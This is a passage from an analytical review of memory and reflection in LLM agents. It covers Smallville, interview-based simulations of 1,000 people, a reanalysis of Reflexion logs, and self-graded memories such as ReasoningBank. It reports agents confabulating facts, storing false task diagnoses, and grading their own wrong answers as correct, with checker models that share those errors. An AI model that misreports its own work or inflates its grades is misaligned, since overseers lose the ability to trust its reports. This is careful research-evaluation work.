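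The reflection about enjoyment probably came from the observation about reading. If so, each step claims a little more than the one below it. Each step is reasonable on its own, since a person who spends hours on a paper probably does care about it, but a bored student with a deadline would produce the same observations. Du illustrates this kind of reflection with the sentence "Klaus has been eating alone and seems withdrawn." A program could check the stream to see whether Klaus has been eating alone, but "seems withdrawn" is an interpretation, and people also eat alone when they are busy.

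A person can follow the pointers from an insight back to the events, but Park and colleagues describe no step that tests whether the cited entries support the insight. An insight that cites only reflections may be several levels away from anything the agent perceived.

An agent's beliefs about its own character can directly affect its behaviour. Feng and colleagues explain that the program builds a short description of each agent by retrieving memories about its core characteristics, its daily occupation and its feelings about its recent progress in life. The prompts for plans and reactions include this description. If it describes Klaus as dedicated to his research, the model is likely to plan a day at his desk. The program then records several hours of work there, which gives the next reflection more evidence that he is dedicated.

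The design permits this loop, although the Smallville paper does not trace a case of it. The loop would make a false belief about oneself different from a false belief about the environment. An agent that wrongly believes it is dedicated to research may become so by acting on the belief, and the record will then support it, whereas avoiding a coffee machine that it wrongly believes rejects mugs does not change the machine. There is also no hidden truth about whether a fictional character enjoys a book, so a belief about him can be accurate only in the sense that his starting description and the record of events support it.

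### The Smallville evaluation

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the agents after the two days. They wrote 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. To test reflections, for example, they asked whom the agent would like to spend time with among the people it had recently met, and why.

One hundred raters each watched a replay of one agent's life, then ranked five answers to one question from each group by how believable they were. One answer came from the full agent, and three came from versions with some or all of the memory switched off. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had watched the same replay, read the agent's memory stream and answered in character. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rank players.

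| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of the memory stream | 21.21 |

The ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, and indicate which answer raters would tend to prefer. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent without memory. Access to reflections raised an agent's rating by about three points. Access to plans raised the rating of an agent without reflections by 1.24 points.

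All the versions drew on the same two days, which the agents had lived through with reflection switched on. The experiment therefore measured how reflections affect an agent's interview answers, not how the town would have developed without reflections. Park and colleagues think the true differences would be larger, but rerunning the town for each version would have produced different events and made the answers hard to compare.

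The more important limitation is that the raters ranked the answers by believability, not truth, although they could have checked doubtful claims against the agent's full memory stream. In one of the paper's examples, Maria without reflections says she doesn't know what to give Wolfgang for his birthday, despite their many conversations. With reflections, she confidently proposes something related to mathematical music composition, perhaps books or software. Whether the second answer is better depends on whether the conversations support it, but it sounds more like a real friend either way.

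The crowdworkers' result is consistent with this. They had seen the record, but the raters still preferred the agents that had any memory. This may be weak evidence about accuracy, since Park and colleagues didn't intend the crowdworkers to represent the best that people can do, and other workers had to redo four of the 25 sets of answers because they were so poor. But it suggests that knowing the record is not enough to do well in this kind of ranking.

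Park and colleagues did check some other answers for accuracy, by asking the agents whether they knew of one another and comparing the answers with the memory streams. The agents had made up six of the 453 answers (1.3%). The researchers also tracked how two pieces of news spread through the town. Over the two days, the number of agents who knew that Sam was running for mayor rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about Isabella's Valentine's Day party rose from one to 13. In every case the researchers found the conversation in which the agent had heard the news.

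These are good results for 2023, but they concern simple questions, each of which can be checked against a particular conversation or meeting. No single entry in the stream could confirm that Klaus is dedicated to his research, and the error rate for such statements could be quite different from 1.3%.

### Embellished answers and an acquired interest

The agents sometimes added details to what they knew, though they did not claim to have experienced events that never happened. Isabella, for example, correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had not discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a book by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

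In Yuriko's case, knowledge from the model's training had leaked into a description of a fictional neighbour. Park and colleagues give a similar explanation for why agents walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom. The agents assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, but the one in Smallville did not. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which applies generative agents to social science, warns of the same problem on a larger scale. Agents simulating a real event may repeat it as the model learned it in training, and the recalled outcome would then look like a prediction.

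Isabella and Yuriko made these errors in interviews, so the errors do not show that the agents had stored false beliefs. But a model also writes the agents' conversations, and the program saves what an agent hears as an observation. If Isabella had told a customer about the announcement, the customer's memory stream would have contained an accurate record of a false statement, and a later reflection could have cited it as evidence. Park and colleagues suggest that someone might do this deliberately, using a carefully written conversation to convince an agent of an event that never happened, but they left this for others to test.

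Beliefs about other agents are hard to check even in the excerpts the paper prints. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have agreed to vote for Sam. In another excerpt, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks Sam is out of touch with the community. John may be wrong about Tom, or Tom may have changed his mind. The excerpts may also come from different points in the simulation, or from different runs.

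Isabella's interest in literature is the closest case to an agent forming a false belief about itself. While she was organising the party, other agents suggested ideas that did not fit her character, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely said no. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues conclude that other agents' interests had shaped her own. They think instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, may have made the agents too cooperative.

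The paper does not trace Isabella's answer to a stored reflection, and at least three explanations fit what it reports. The program may have stored a reflection that Isabella cares about literature, based on her friendly replies. It may have stored no such belief but retrieved the conversation about Shakespeare when she was asked. Or the model may simply have agreed with a leading question, in which case Isabella might have claimed an interest in some unrelated subject just as readily. Searching her stream for the reflection and its citations would test the first explanation, and asking her about an interest that nobody had ever mentioned would help to test the third. The distinction matters because a stored belief would reappear in later plans, whereas an agreeable answer in an interview might have no further effect.

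### Simulations of real people

Researchers have since used generative agents to study policy questions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists simulations of economic activity, vaccine hesitancy, diplomatic positions, team formation at a job fair, and a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents. Believable answers are not enough for purposes like these, because a convincing simulation could still mislead the people who rely on it.

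Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by basing each agent on a real person. An automated interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 people in the United States for two hours, and the researchers built one agent from each transcript. The agents and the people then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

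The method includes a new form of reflection, in which GPT-4o reads the transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and writes up to 20 observations each time. The program saves these notes once. When a question arrives, the model picks the expert who could best answer it, and the program adds that expert's notes to the transcript. The notes have no recency score, so repeated use does not make a note more prominent. They also always come with the full transcript, whereas in Smallville the program can retrieve a belief without its supporting observations.

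The notes vary in how far they go beyond the interview. The demographer's note on one man gives his job and monthly income, which anyone could check in the transcript. The psychologist's note describes a strong desire for personal freedom, inferred from his enjoyment of travelling for work and his frustration with an overprotective mother. The political scientist's note is more careful, identifying him as a Republican but adding that he supports abortion rights and the legalisation of marijuana.

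The agents gave the same survey answers as the people they simulated 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The participants themselves repeated only 81.25% of their answers two weeks later. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents built only from age, race, gender and political views reached 0.71. In economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, the interview did not significantly reduce the size of the agents' errors.

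Unlike the believability ranking, this tests the agents against people, but the score covers only their final answers, not their notes. Each answer drew on both the transcript and the notes, so 0.85 doesn't measure how accurate the notes were. An accurate transcript could make up for a bad note, and an agent can choose the right survey option for the wrong reason.

The automated interviewer in the same project also writes notes about the person it is interviewing, and one example in the paper slightly overgeneralises from a remark about a childhood home. A participant says that they were born in New Hampshire and really enjoyed nature there, and the note describes them as outdoorsy, "with potentially a lot of time spent outdoors". The interviewer chooses its next question using the accumulated notes and only the latest 5,000 characters of the conversation, so it will eventually have the note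 but not the original remark. The error matters little here, since the notes only guide follow-up questions and the participant can correct a wrong impression.

A later revision of the paper reports a pattern consistent with overgeneralisation on a larger scale. Across pairs of survey questions, the answers of the GPT-4o interview agents were more than twice as strongly correlated as those of the participants, so an agent's view on one issue was easier to predict from its view on another than a real person's would be. An agent that reasons from a general label such as "progressive" would produce this pattern. The experts' notes may not be the cause, however, because the model could infer the same labels directly from the transcript.

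### Tests of the beliefs themselves

Few studies seem to test directly whether generative agents' higher-level beliefs match their record of events. Most related work measures something else. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) interviews agents before and after a simulation and treats answers that stay the same across repeated trials as more resilient beliefs. This is a sensible way to find out what an agent believes, but an agent can consistently repeat a false belief. The revised study of 1,000 people provides evidence that consistent answers can be inaccurate. With Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations repeated their own survey answers far more reliably than the participants repeated theirs, yet the simulations built from interviews matched only about 69% of the participants' answers.

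*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes a benchmark for the memory of generative agents and stresses consistency, discretion and appropriate forgetting, qualities that people notice when dealing with an agent. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* reports that memory degraded over long simulations and that agents' behaviour could become more alike. Isabella's acquired interest in literature would be an early sign of this convergence, if it is a real change and not just an agreeable answer.

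*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of reflection on behaviour. Its agents play a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another player, and they gossip about how others have behaved. Without the reflection module, the strongest reasoning models still cooperated almost all the time, whereas Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped cooperating altogether. Several other models without a reasoning mode still cooperated more than 90% of the time. Reflection therefore seems to have kept some models cooperating, but the comparison does not show that what they wrote about one another was true, because a mistakenly generous view of the other players could have had the same effect.

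Reflexion allows a closer comparison between stored reflections and the record, because the environment defines the task and logs what the agent did. *Honest Lying* (2026) uses such logs to look for false accounts of a task that an agent stores and reuses in later trials.

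## Reflexion's logs re-examined: wrong diagnoses that repeat

Shinn and colleagues published their code and the logs of their runs, including some that aren't in the paper. In *Honest Lying*, a preprint from June 2026, Dixit, Kamal and Oates checked whether the reflections in these logs described the tasks correctly. They conclude that the agent sometimes stored a false account of its task and acted on it for many trials, even though the environment presented the right task again after every reset. They call this memory confabulation. In medicine, confabulation means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, and the medical reference StatPearls describes it as "honest lying".

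In the ALFWorld logs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, played 134 games with up to 15 trials each. The study covers the 50 games in which the agent needed at least one reflection. It gives good evidence that the agent repeated its reflections, but much weaker evidence that the repetition did harm, partly because several of its figures are inconsistent with each other.

### The Reflection Repetition Rate

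Dixit and colleagues define the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) as the share of reflections, after the first, that nearly copy an earlier one:

RRR = (reflections after the first that match an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

The study counts two reflections as matching if their similarity is at least 0.85, as measured by SequenceMatcher, a text-comparison tool in Python. According to Python's documentation, the tool calculates 2M/T, where T is the total number of characters in both texts and M is the number that match. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

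Take an invented memory with four reflections:

- r(0): "I should have heated the tomato in the microwave."
- r(1): "I should have cooled the tomato in the microwave."
- r(2): "The task is about a mug, so I must find a mug."
- r(3): "I should have cooled the tomato in the microwave."

r(0) and r(1) have 49 characters each and differ in only four letters, so 45 characters match. Their similarity is 2 × 45 / 98 = 0.92, and r(1) counts as a repeat. r(2) has too little in common with either of them. r(3) is identical to r(1), so it also counts. Two of the three later reflections are repeats, which gives an RRR of 0.67. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when its RRR is 0.5 or more, so this one is frozen.

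The RRR measures repeated wording, so finding out whether the repeated text is wrong requires a separate check. In the example, r(1) counts as a copy of r(0) although heating and cooling are opposite instructions. A correct lesson repeated word for word would also count as a copy. The RRR can also fail to detect a false lesson that the agent rephrases. On one HumanEval problem, it was only 0.50 even though the agent gave the same diagnosis in all nine reflections.

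### Sixteen games with frozen memories

The memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 games (32%). These games took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. Across all 50, the rank correlation between the RRR and the number of trials was 0.81. Dixit and colleagues infer that a frozen memory reliably predicts failure.

Some of that correlation is built into the measure. The trial counts appear to be counts of reflections, and an agent that has written only one reflection can't have repeated itself. The other 34 games averaged 1.5, so about half of them, or more, must have had only one reflection. A hard game also gives the agent more chances to repeat itself, whatever effect the repetition has.

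To check the content of the reflections, the researchers took each game's target object from its directory name and searched the reflections for it. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 games named the right object. The researchers count any reflection that omits the object as confabulated, which is too broad, because a reflection like "I should check the drawers before the shelves" might be good advice without naming the object.

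The individual cases are more convincing than the total. In game 22, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The reflections also had the wrong object and destination in games 20 and 41. In games 106, 113 and 118, they had the right destination but the wrong object. These six games account for 60 of the 121 reflections. It's unclear how many of the other 61 named a wrong object and how many named none.

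The agent went wrong in a different way in game 35, where it had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It followed a search route from its reflections that suited another room. It also tried to use an object without first going to it, apparently because its memory gave the wrong location for the object.

Reflexion's limit of three stored reflections evidently didn't help in game 22, where the fourteenth reflection still mentioned the tomato. The self-reflection model may have copied the tomato from one reflection to the next or kept getting it from somewhere else.

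### Where the tomato came from

The task statement was in the agent's context at every trial, so the agent didn't need feedback to know that its task involved a mug. Being told only that it had failed therefore can't by itself explain the tomato.

The prompt is a likelier source. Shinn and colleagues gave their agent the same two worked examples that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) explains that these examples always show the same type of task as the agent's own, but may involve other objects and places. An agent with a cooling task therefore reads cooling examples first. In *prompts 目录说明*, an online guide in Chinese to ReAct's prompt files, the instruction in the cooling example is "cool some tomato and put it in microwave". A similar prompt in *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) uses a potato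 and a microwave.

If the guide is accurate, the wrong object and the wrong destination in game 22 both match the example in the agent's prompt. The agent would then have confused the example with its own task, which is a different mistake from inventing a cause for its failure. ReAct agents are known to depend on their examples, which makes this more plausible. The example needn't have been in the self-reflection model's prompt. The actor could have copied the tomato from the example into its thoughts, which are part of the trajectory given to the self-reflection model.

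But the guide is a secondary source, and the match covers only one game. One could easily test the explanation by replacing the tomato in the example with an apple and seeing whether the reflections change too. Dixit and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

A more mundane explanation is a mix-up in the records. "Put a cool tomato in microwave" is also a real ALFWorld task, with a run included in *Act More, Decide Less* (2026). If the reanalysis paired game 22's reflections with the wrong game file, the reflections could have been right about their own task. A systematic mismatch could also produce a count as extreme as 0 of 121. There's no direct evidence of this, but it should be easy to check in the public logs. Dixit and colleagues could also have helped rule it out by reporting how often reflections named the right object in the 34 games without frozen memories.

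### Binary feedback and invented causes

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false diagnoses to binary feedback. In their account, the self-reflection model can't tell which action caused the failure, so it writes an explanation that merely sounds plausible. A failed unit test gives more information than binary feedback because it identifies a particular input.

Earlier work supports part of this account. *Self-Contrast* (2024) examined cases where a model reviewed a wrong answer and failed to correct it. When the researchers repeated the review, the model kept making specific but incorrect criticisms in 53.5% of these cases, and in 45.3% its criticisms varied almost at random. Models can therefore misdiagnose an answer without repeating the same criticism, and the RRR would miss many of those errors. *ReflectEvo* (2025) also reports that flawed reflections led small models to repeat mistakes.

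To test the effect of feedback, Dixit and colleagues compared the logs from four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Feedback | Cases counted as frozen |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Binary | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | Binary | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| ALFWorld | Binary | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The HotpotQA figure instead counts the questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, regardless of what its reflections said. The paper also lists an average RRR of 0.059 for HotpotQA, but its text describes this as the rate at which wrong answers became right from one trial to the next. Dixit and colleagues then compare it with the repetition rates for ALFWorld (64%) and WebShop (83%). The comparison makes no sense because a high rate is good for HotpotQA but bad for the other two.

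They also state that the agent corrected itself nearly ten times as often on HumanEval as on HotpotQA. This seems to be the same mistake, because HumanEval's average RRR of 0.59 is ten times 0.059. The HotpotQA results are best left out of the comparison.

Among the remaining tasks, the gap between WebShop and HumanEval is large. The gap between ALFWorld and HumanEval could easily be due to chance, since there were only 23 HumanEval problems (a two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.2). The tasks also differ in many ways besides their feedback. A better experiment would give one agent the same tasks and vary how detailed the feedback is.

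The WebShop reflections fit the explanation fairly well, though many were unhelpful rather than false. In 121 of the 218 reflections from frozen memories (56%), the agent described the symptom, such as clicking on the wrong item, but didn't say whether the size, colour or price was wrong. It couldn't tell from the verdict which requirement the purchase violated.

The agent can also misdiagnose bugs when it has unit tests. It sometimes writes faulty tests for itself, and even a correct test shows only the symptom of a bug. On HumanEval problem 32, which calls for a search between two bounds, the agent wrote nine times that its program did not update the bounds. It never worked out which input made the program loop forever or why the bounds failed to converge.

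*R³L* (2026), which trains models to reflect and retry, gives a more optimistic account of reflection in ALFWorld, describing most failures as individual wrong actions that are easy to diagnose and fix. That is hard to reconcile with the 16 frozen games, but the trained models may be better at diagnosis than GPT-3.5-turbo was.

### The rerun without memory

A frozen memory might be a result of failure rather than its cause, so Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 games with GPT-3.5-turbo, erasing the memory before each trial, with a limit of ten trials. The agent solved games 31 and 97, which both involved examining an object under a lamp, in one trial each. With memory, the logs list seven and eight trials for these games. Dixit and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the stored reflections did harm. The agent failed the other 14 games, and they conclude that these were beyond its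 ability whatever was in its memory.

This conclusion depends on whether the original runs succeeded, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Its main table lists between 2 and 14 trials for each of the 16 original runs but gives a total of 0 solved. Each number carries a dagger that the table's note doesn't explain. The note describes the column as trials-to-solve, and the text states that these games took 7.6 trials to solve, which is the column's average. If none of the runs succeeded, the seven and eight trials listed for games 31 and 97 would not show how long those games took to solve, and the comparison with the rerun would not be valid.

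It seems more likely that most of the original runs succeeded. The 16 numbers add up to 121, the total number of reflections, so each is probably the count for one game. Since Reflexion writes a reflection after every failure, an agent that failed all 15 trials should have 14 or 15, depending on whether the program writes one after the last trial. Only game 22 has that many. Shinn and colleagues also reported that their agent completed 130 of the 134 games, but they mention GPT-3 and 12 trials, so those may be different runs.

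If this reading is right, the agent with memory solved many of the games within ten trials, since ten of the 14 that it couldn't solve without memory had fewer than ten reflections in the original logs. Memory may therefore have helped in these ten games, even when it contained the wrong object. One possible reason, given what Bai and colleagues found in their action logs, is that reading any reflection makes an agent less likely to repeat a failed sequence exactly. But the model or the environment's software may also have changed between the original runs and the rerun, so memory may not be the only difference between them.

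The evidence from games 31 and 97 also has problems. If "one trial" means the first attempt, memory can't explain the difference, because the original agent also had an empty memory on its first attempt, and it failed. "One trial" could instead mean one failure followed by a success, which would match how the paper seems to count trials elsewhere. The comparison would then be more meaningful, but it still appears to rest on a single rerun of each game.

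The researchers also selected these games because the agent's reflections kept repeating, which favours games where the original agent had been slow. When a slow result is partly bad luck, the next attempt will tend to be faster with or without memory. The researchers could have tested this by rerunning both games several times with memory switched on. They acknowledge that two games give little statistical power.

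### Quoting the failed step and extracting failures by program

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways to make the reflections more accurate. In the simpler one, the self-reflection model has to quote the exact action that failed and the environment's response, state the cause in one sentence, and write a plan that names exact objects. With this method, the agent solved the same two games as it did when its memory was erased. Quoting ensures that the reflection refers to a real step, but the cause is still the model's guess, and the results of *BenchTrace* suggest that identifying the right step helps little without also identifying the right cause.

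In the other method, a program searches the trajectory for actions that received the reply "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. It puts these failures and the task statement into the reflection prompt. The prompt also contains instructions for the model to explain each failure and write a new plan, and not to invent its own interpretation.

The table shows the number of trials each version needed. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, used ordinary Reflexion.

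| Games | Original logs | No memory | Quoted step | Extracted failures | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (lamp) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 97 (lamp) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 35 (lamp) | 13 | Unsolved | Unsolved | 4 | Unsolved |
| 13 others (put an object somewhere) | 2 to 14 | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved | Unsolved |

Extraction was the only method that solved game 35. The program pointed out an action that had got the reply "Nothing happens", and the agent then looked for another desk lamp and completed the task. This is the study's best example of more detailed feedback helping an agent. It also shows that a game the agent fails without memory can still be within its ability, contrary to what Dixit and colleagues had assumed.

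With extraction, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, compared with none in the old logs, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The new prompt also restates the task and asks for exact objects, and those two additions alone might have improved object naming just as much. Dixit and colleagues didn't report a new run of ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5-turbo, so the comparison is between old logs and new runs.

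Even the total of 156 reflections is puzzling. Thirteen unsolved games with ten trials each would give 130 reflections, and the three solved games would add about seven, for a total of about 137. The paper attributes the 22 misses mainly to game 4, where the search for the word "SoapBar" caused problems, but one game with ten trials should have at most ten reflections. The 86% is therefore only a rough figure.

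All 13 games that no method solved require the agent to put an object somewhere. The other three games only require it to examine something under a lamp. The put tasks may be harder, since most have more steps. But the reruns might have had a technical fault that stopped the agent from putting objects down, such as a mismatch between the commands in the prompt and those the environment accepted. This is speculation, but it would explain why a newer model failed in the same 13 games and why the original agent seems to have solved most of them.

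An extraction program can find only failures that leave a visible sign. In the mug game at the start, the agent's mistake was leaving out a step, so the program would have found no rejected action. *R³L* gives a similar example from ALFWorld, in which an agent looking for a keychain made no invalid moves but searched unsystematically. A model-written reflection identified that problem.

On HumanEval, Dixit and colleagues extracted the failed test and the type of error for the four problems with frozen memories. The agent solved two of the four before this change and two after, gaining problem 84 and losing problem 77. They suggest that the new prompt disrupted a working strategy for problem 77. (One passage in the paper lists problem 84 as still unsolved, but the results table and another passage list it as solved.) Extraction can't explain the gain, because the agent solved problem 84 on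 its first attempt, before it had written any reflections.

The average RRR for these problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the two problems solved on the first attempt counted as zero. On the two problems where the agent wrote reflections, repetition increased, from 0.50 to 0.75 on problem 32 and from 0.50 to 1.00 on problem 77. All 18 reflections mentioned the error type, which the prompt had supplied. With so few problems, this isn't strong evidence against extraction, but it doesn't support the claim that extraction broke up the frozen memories.

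### Newer models

With GPT-4o-mini and ordinary Reflexion, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only two of the 16 games. Its average RRR was 0.53, so it still repeated itself a good deal. Naming the wrong object therefore seems to be a weakness of GPT-3.5-turbo or of the old logs, rather than an inevitable result of binary feedback.

GPT-4o-mini wrote its reflections as numbered lists, and the agent began to send similar planning text to the environment instead of commands. In game 118, this went on for nine trials, and the environment returned "Nothing happens" at every step. In a run with extracted failures, the agent wrote "check shelf 1 for book" when the environment required "go to shelf 1", and kept sending invalid commands for 47 steps. Dixit and colleagues classify these as new types of confabulation. They seem closer to formatting errors, since the agent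 had the right task but expressed its actions in the wrong form.

Repetitive reflections also occur in other models. In *ReFlect* (2026), a Qwen model and Llama-3.3-70B had to check their progress during long tasks, and 90 of 100 reflections consisted of stock phrases such as "No contradictions with earlier steps." The models changed course in only one of 120 runs, and that change replaced one wrong answer with another. People seem to reflect differently. In *TEC* (2026), which collects 2,946 reflections that people wrote after failed attempts, the plans varied with the diagnosis. For example, people who blamed the format of their answer planned to correct the format 57% of the time. The two results aren't directly comparable, however, because the models in *ReFlect* were reviewing unfinished work without a failure signal.

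## Self-graded memory: failures stored as successes

In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5-turbo misdiagnosed its failures, but it had a reliable signal that it had failed. An agent that queries a company's database or answers questions often gets no such signal, because nobody checks its work right away. Developers can instead have a language model judge each run. If the model judges its own run and wrongly passes it, the agent stores a failure as a success and may copy it later. There is good evidence that self-graded memories contain many false successes, but also that agents with such memories can do better than agents with none.

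### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-graded memory for agents that browse websites or fix software. After a web task, the same model that ran the agent judges the result. It reads the user's request, the record of the run, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer, and returns "success" or "failure".

The verdict determines the next instruction. After a success, the model must explain why the run succeeded and summarise strategies that would work elsewhere. After a failure, it must reflect on the causes and write lessons that would prevent them. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of lessons from chance outcomes, reports that the instructions in the released code differ slightly from the printed ones. The model writes up to three lessons per run, and the program adds them to the memory without removing any. For a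 new task, the program retrieves the lessons from the most similar past task, whether that run passed or failed.

A wrong verdict leads the model to explain something that didn't happen, as with the faulty tests that Reflexion's agent wrote for itself. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the date of their first purchase from a shop. An agent without memory looks only at the table of recent orders and gives the date of the latest one. The agent with ReasoningBank has a better lesson in memory, looks through the full order history and finds the right date. If the judge had passed the first agent's run, the model would have had to explain a success, and might have written "The Recent Orders table shows purchase dates." That statement is true, but as a lesson it would encourage the shortcut that caused the error.

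The method improved results with every model tested. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Lessons from failures contributed to the gains. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with both kinds. But the rate with both kinds fell to 44.4% when the program retrieved lessons from four past tasks instead of one.

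These gains came despite a fairly inaccurate judge. On the shopping tasks, only 72.7% of its verdicts matched the benchmark's. To test how much error the method tolerates, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the verdicts with correct ones and flipped a set share of them at random. Success rates were similar at simulated accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with no errors. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to judging errors.

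Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than a real judge's errors. A random flip is as likely to affect an obvious failure as a convincing one, but a real judge is more likely to pass a failed run that looks successful, and may do so again on the next similar task. The simulation can't show the effect of these repeated errors. In the main results, though, memory still helped on these tasks despite the real judge's errors.

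### From judging errors to false successes

A judge's accuracy doesn't directly give the share of stored successes that are false, which also depends on how often the agent is right. Let a be the share of runs that are right, s the share of right runs that the judge passes, and w the share of wrong runs that it passes:

share of false successes = (1 − a)w / (as + (1 − a)w)

Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 runs right, and the judge passes 95% of right runs and 40% of wrong ones. The memory then stores 66.5 right runs and 12 wrong ones as successes, so 15% of its stored successes are false. If the agent got only 30 runs right, the same judge would pass 28.5 right runs and 28 wrong ones, and about half of the stored successes would be false. A self-graded memory is therefore least reliable when the agent is weak at its task and most needs help.

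Some programs use the grades to decide which memories to retrieve. The preprint *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that picks memories at random with weights of e^(Q/T). Q is the stored grade, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a smaller T makes passed runs more likely to be picked. The table applies this rule to the 100 runs in the first example and gives the share of retrieved runs that are wrong.

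| Use of grades in retrieval | With perfect grades | With the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 30% | 30% |
| T = 1 | 14% | 22% |
| T = 0.5 | 5% | 18% |
| Passed runs only | 0% | 15% |

Favouring high grades helps in this example because the judge is better than chance. But however strongly the program favours high grades, the share of wrong runs can't fall below 15%. The judge gave high grades to all the wrong runs that remain, while the 18 failures it identified, which could have served as warnings, no longer appear.

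False grades can do harm even if they don't affect which memories are retrieved. If the agent sees each memory's grade, it may copy a run marked as a success more readily than the same run marked as a failure.

### The Echo Gap

Asadolahi and colleagues call the combination of inflated grades and reuse the Echo Gap. They define a memory's bias as its grade minus its true value, so a wrong answer with a passing grade has a bias of 1. An Echo Gap exists if wrong memories have a positive bias on average and the most inflated ones are reused most. When grades are pass-or-fail and retrieval favours high grades, the second condition follows almost automatically, so the size of the inflation matters more.

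The researchers had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers didn't determine the correct answers the same way for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

In one memory of 300 answers by Haiku, only 15 of the 144 answers it had marked correct were right, so about nine in ten stored successes were false. This is partly because the questions were hard. The correlations in the paper imply that Haiku answered only 16 of the 300 correctly, and with so few right answers, even a fairly strict grader would store mostly false successes. The correlations also imply that Haiku marked 129 of its 284 wrong answers correct, or 45%. The reported rate is only 31%, so the two figures probably come from different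 sets of answers.

### Why a second judge may share the error

One remedy is to have another model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on Haiku's memory and measured how well each checker's verdicts correlated with the truth and how strongly its errors correlated with Haiku's. A good checker should score high on the first and near zero on the second.

| Checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's |
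|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of the three | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Checker with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The stronger GPT models were better at recognising the truth, but they tended to make the same errors as Haiku, even though a different company had trained them. Averaging the verdicts didn't help, since the errors of the two strongest checkers correlated at 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. This is probably because models learn from much of the same text, so they often accept the same plausible but false answers.

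A little algebra shows why shared errors matter. Suppose the program moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's verdict. Split the checker's error into β times the original bias b and an unrelated part η. The bias that remains is:

new bias = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη

If α is 0.5 and the checker's errors are unrelated to the original ones (β = 0), the first term is half the old bias. With the same α, three-quarters of the old bias remains if β is 0.5. If β is 1, all of it remains, and the correction only adds the checker's other mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues' Error-Independence Assumption requires a checker to both track the truth and avoid the original bias.

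A checker that shares some of the agent's errors can still help somewhat. Before any correction, Haiku's grades correlated with the truth at 0.22. Lowering the grades of memories that GPT-5.4 rejected raised this to 0.32, and using the checker with retrieved evidence raised it to 0.81. The checker with evidence works well partly because it has information the agent lacked. Finding evidence for a factual answer is close to looking the answer up, and an agent with the same evidence could have used it before answering.

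### Signs of failure in a database query

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested whether inflated grades affect an agent's work. They used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent translates into SQL, the language for querying databases. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar past questions along with their queries and grades, plans and writes a new query, grades it, and stores the result. The grades don't affect which past questions are retrieved, but the agent can see them.

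The grader passed 90% of correct queries and 76% of wrong ones. With about 46% of the queries wrong, the formula above gives 42% as the share of stored successes that were actually failures, which matches what the researchers found in the memory.

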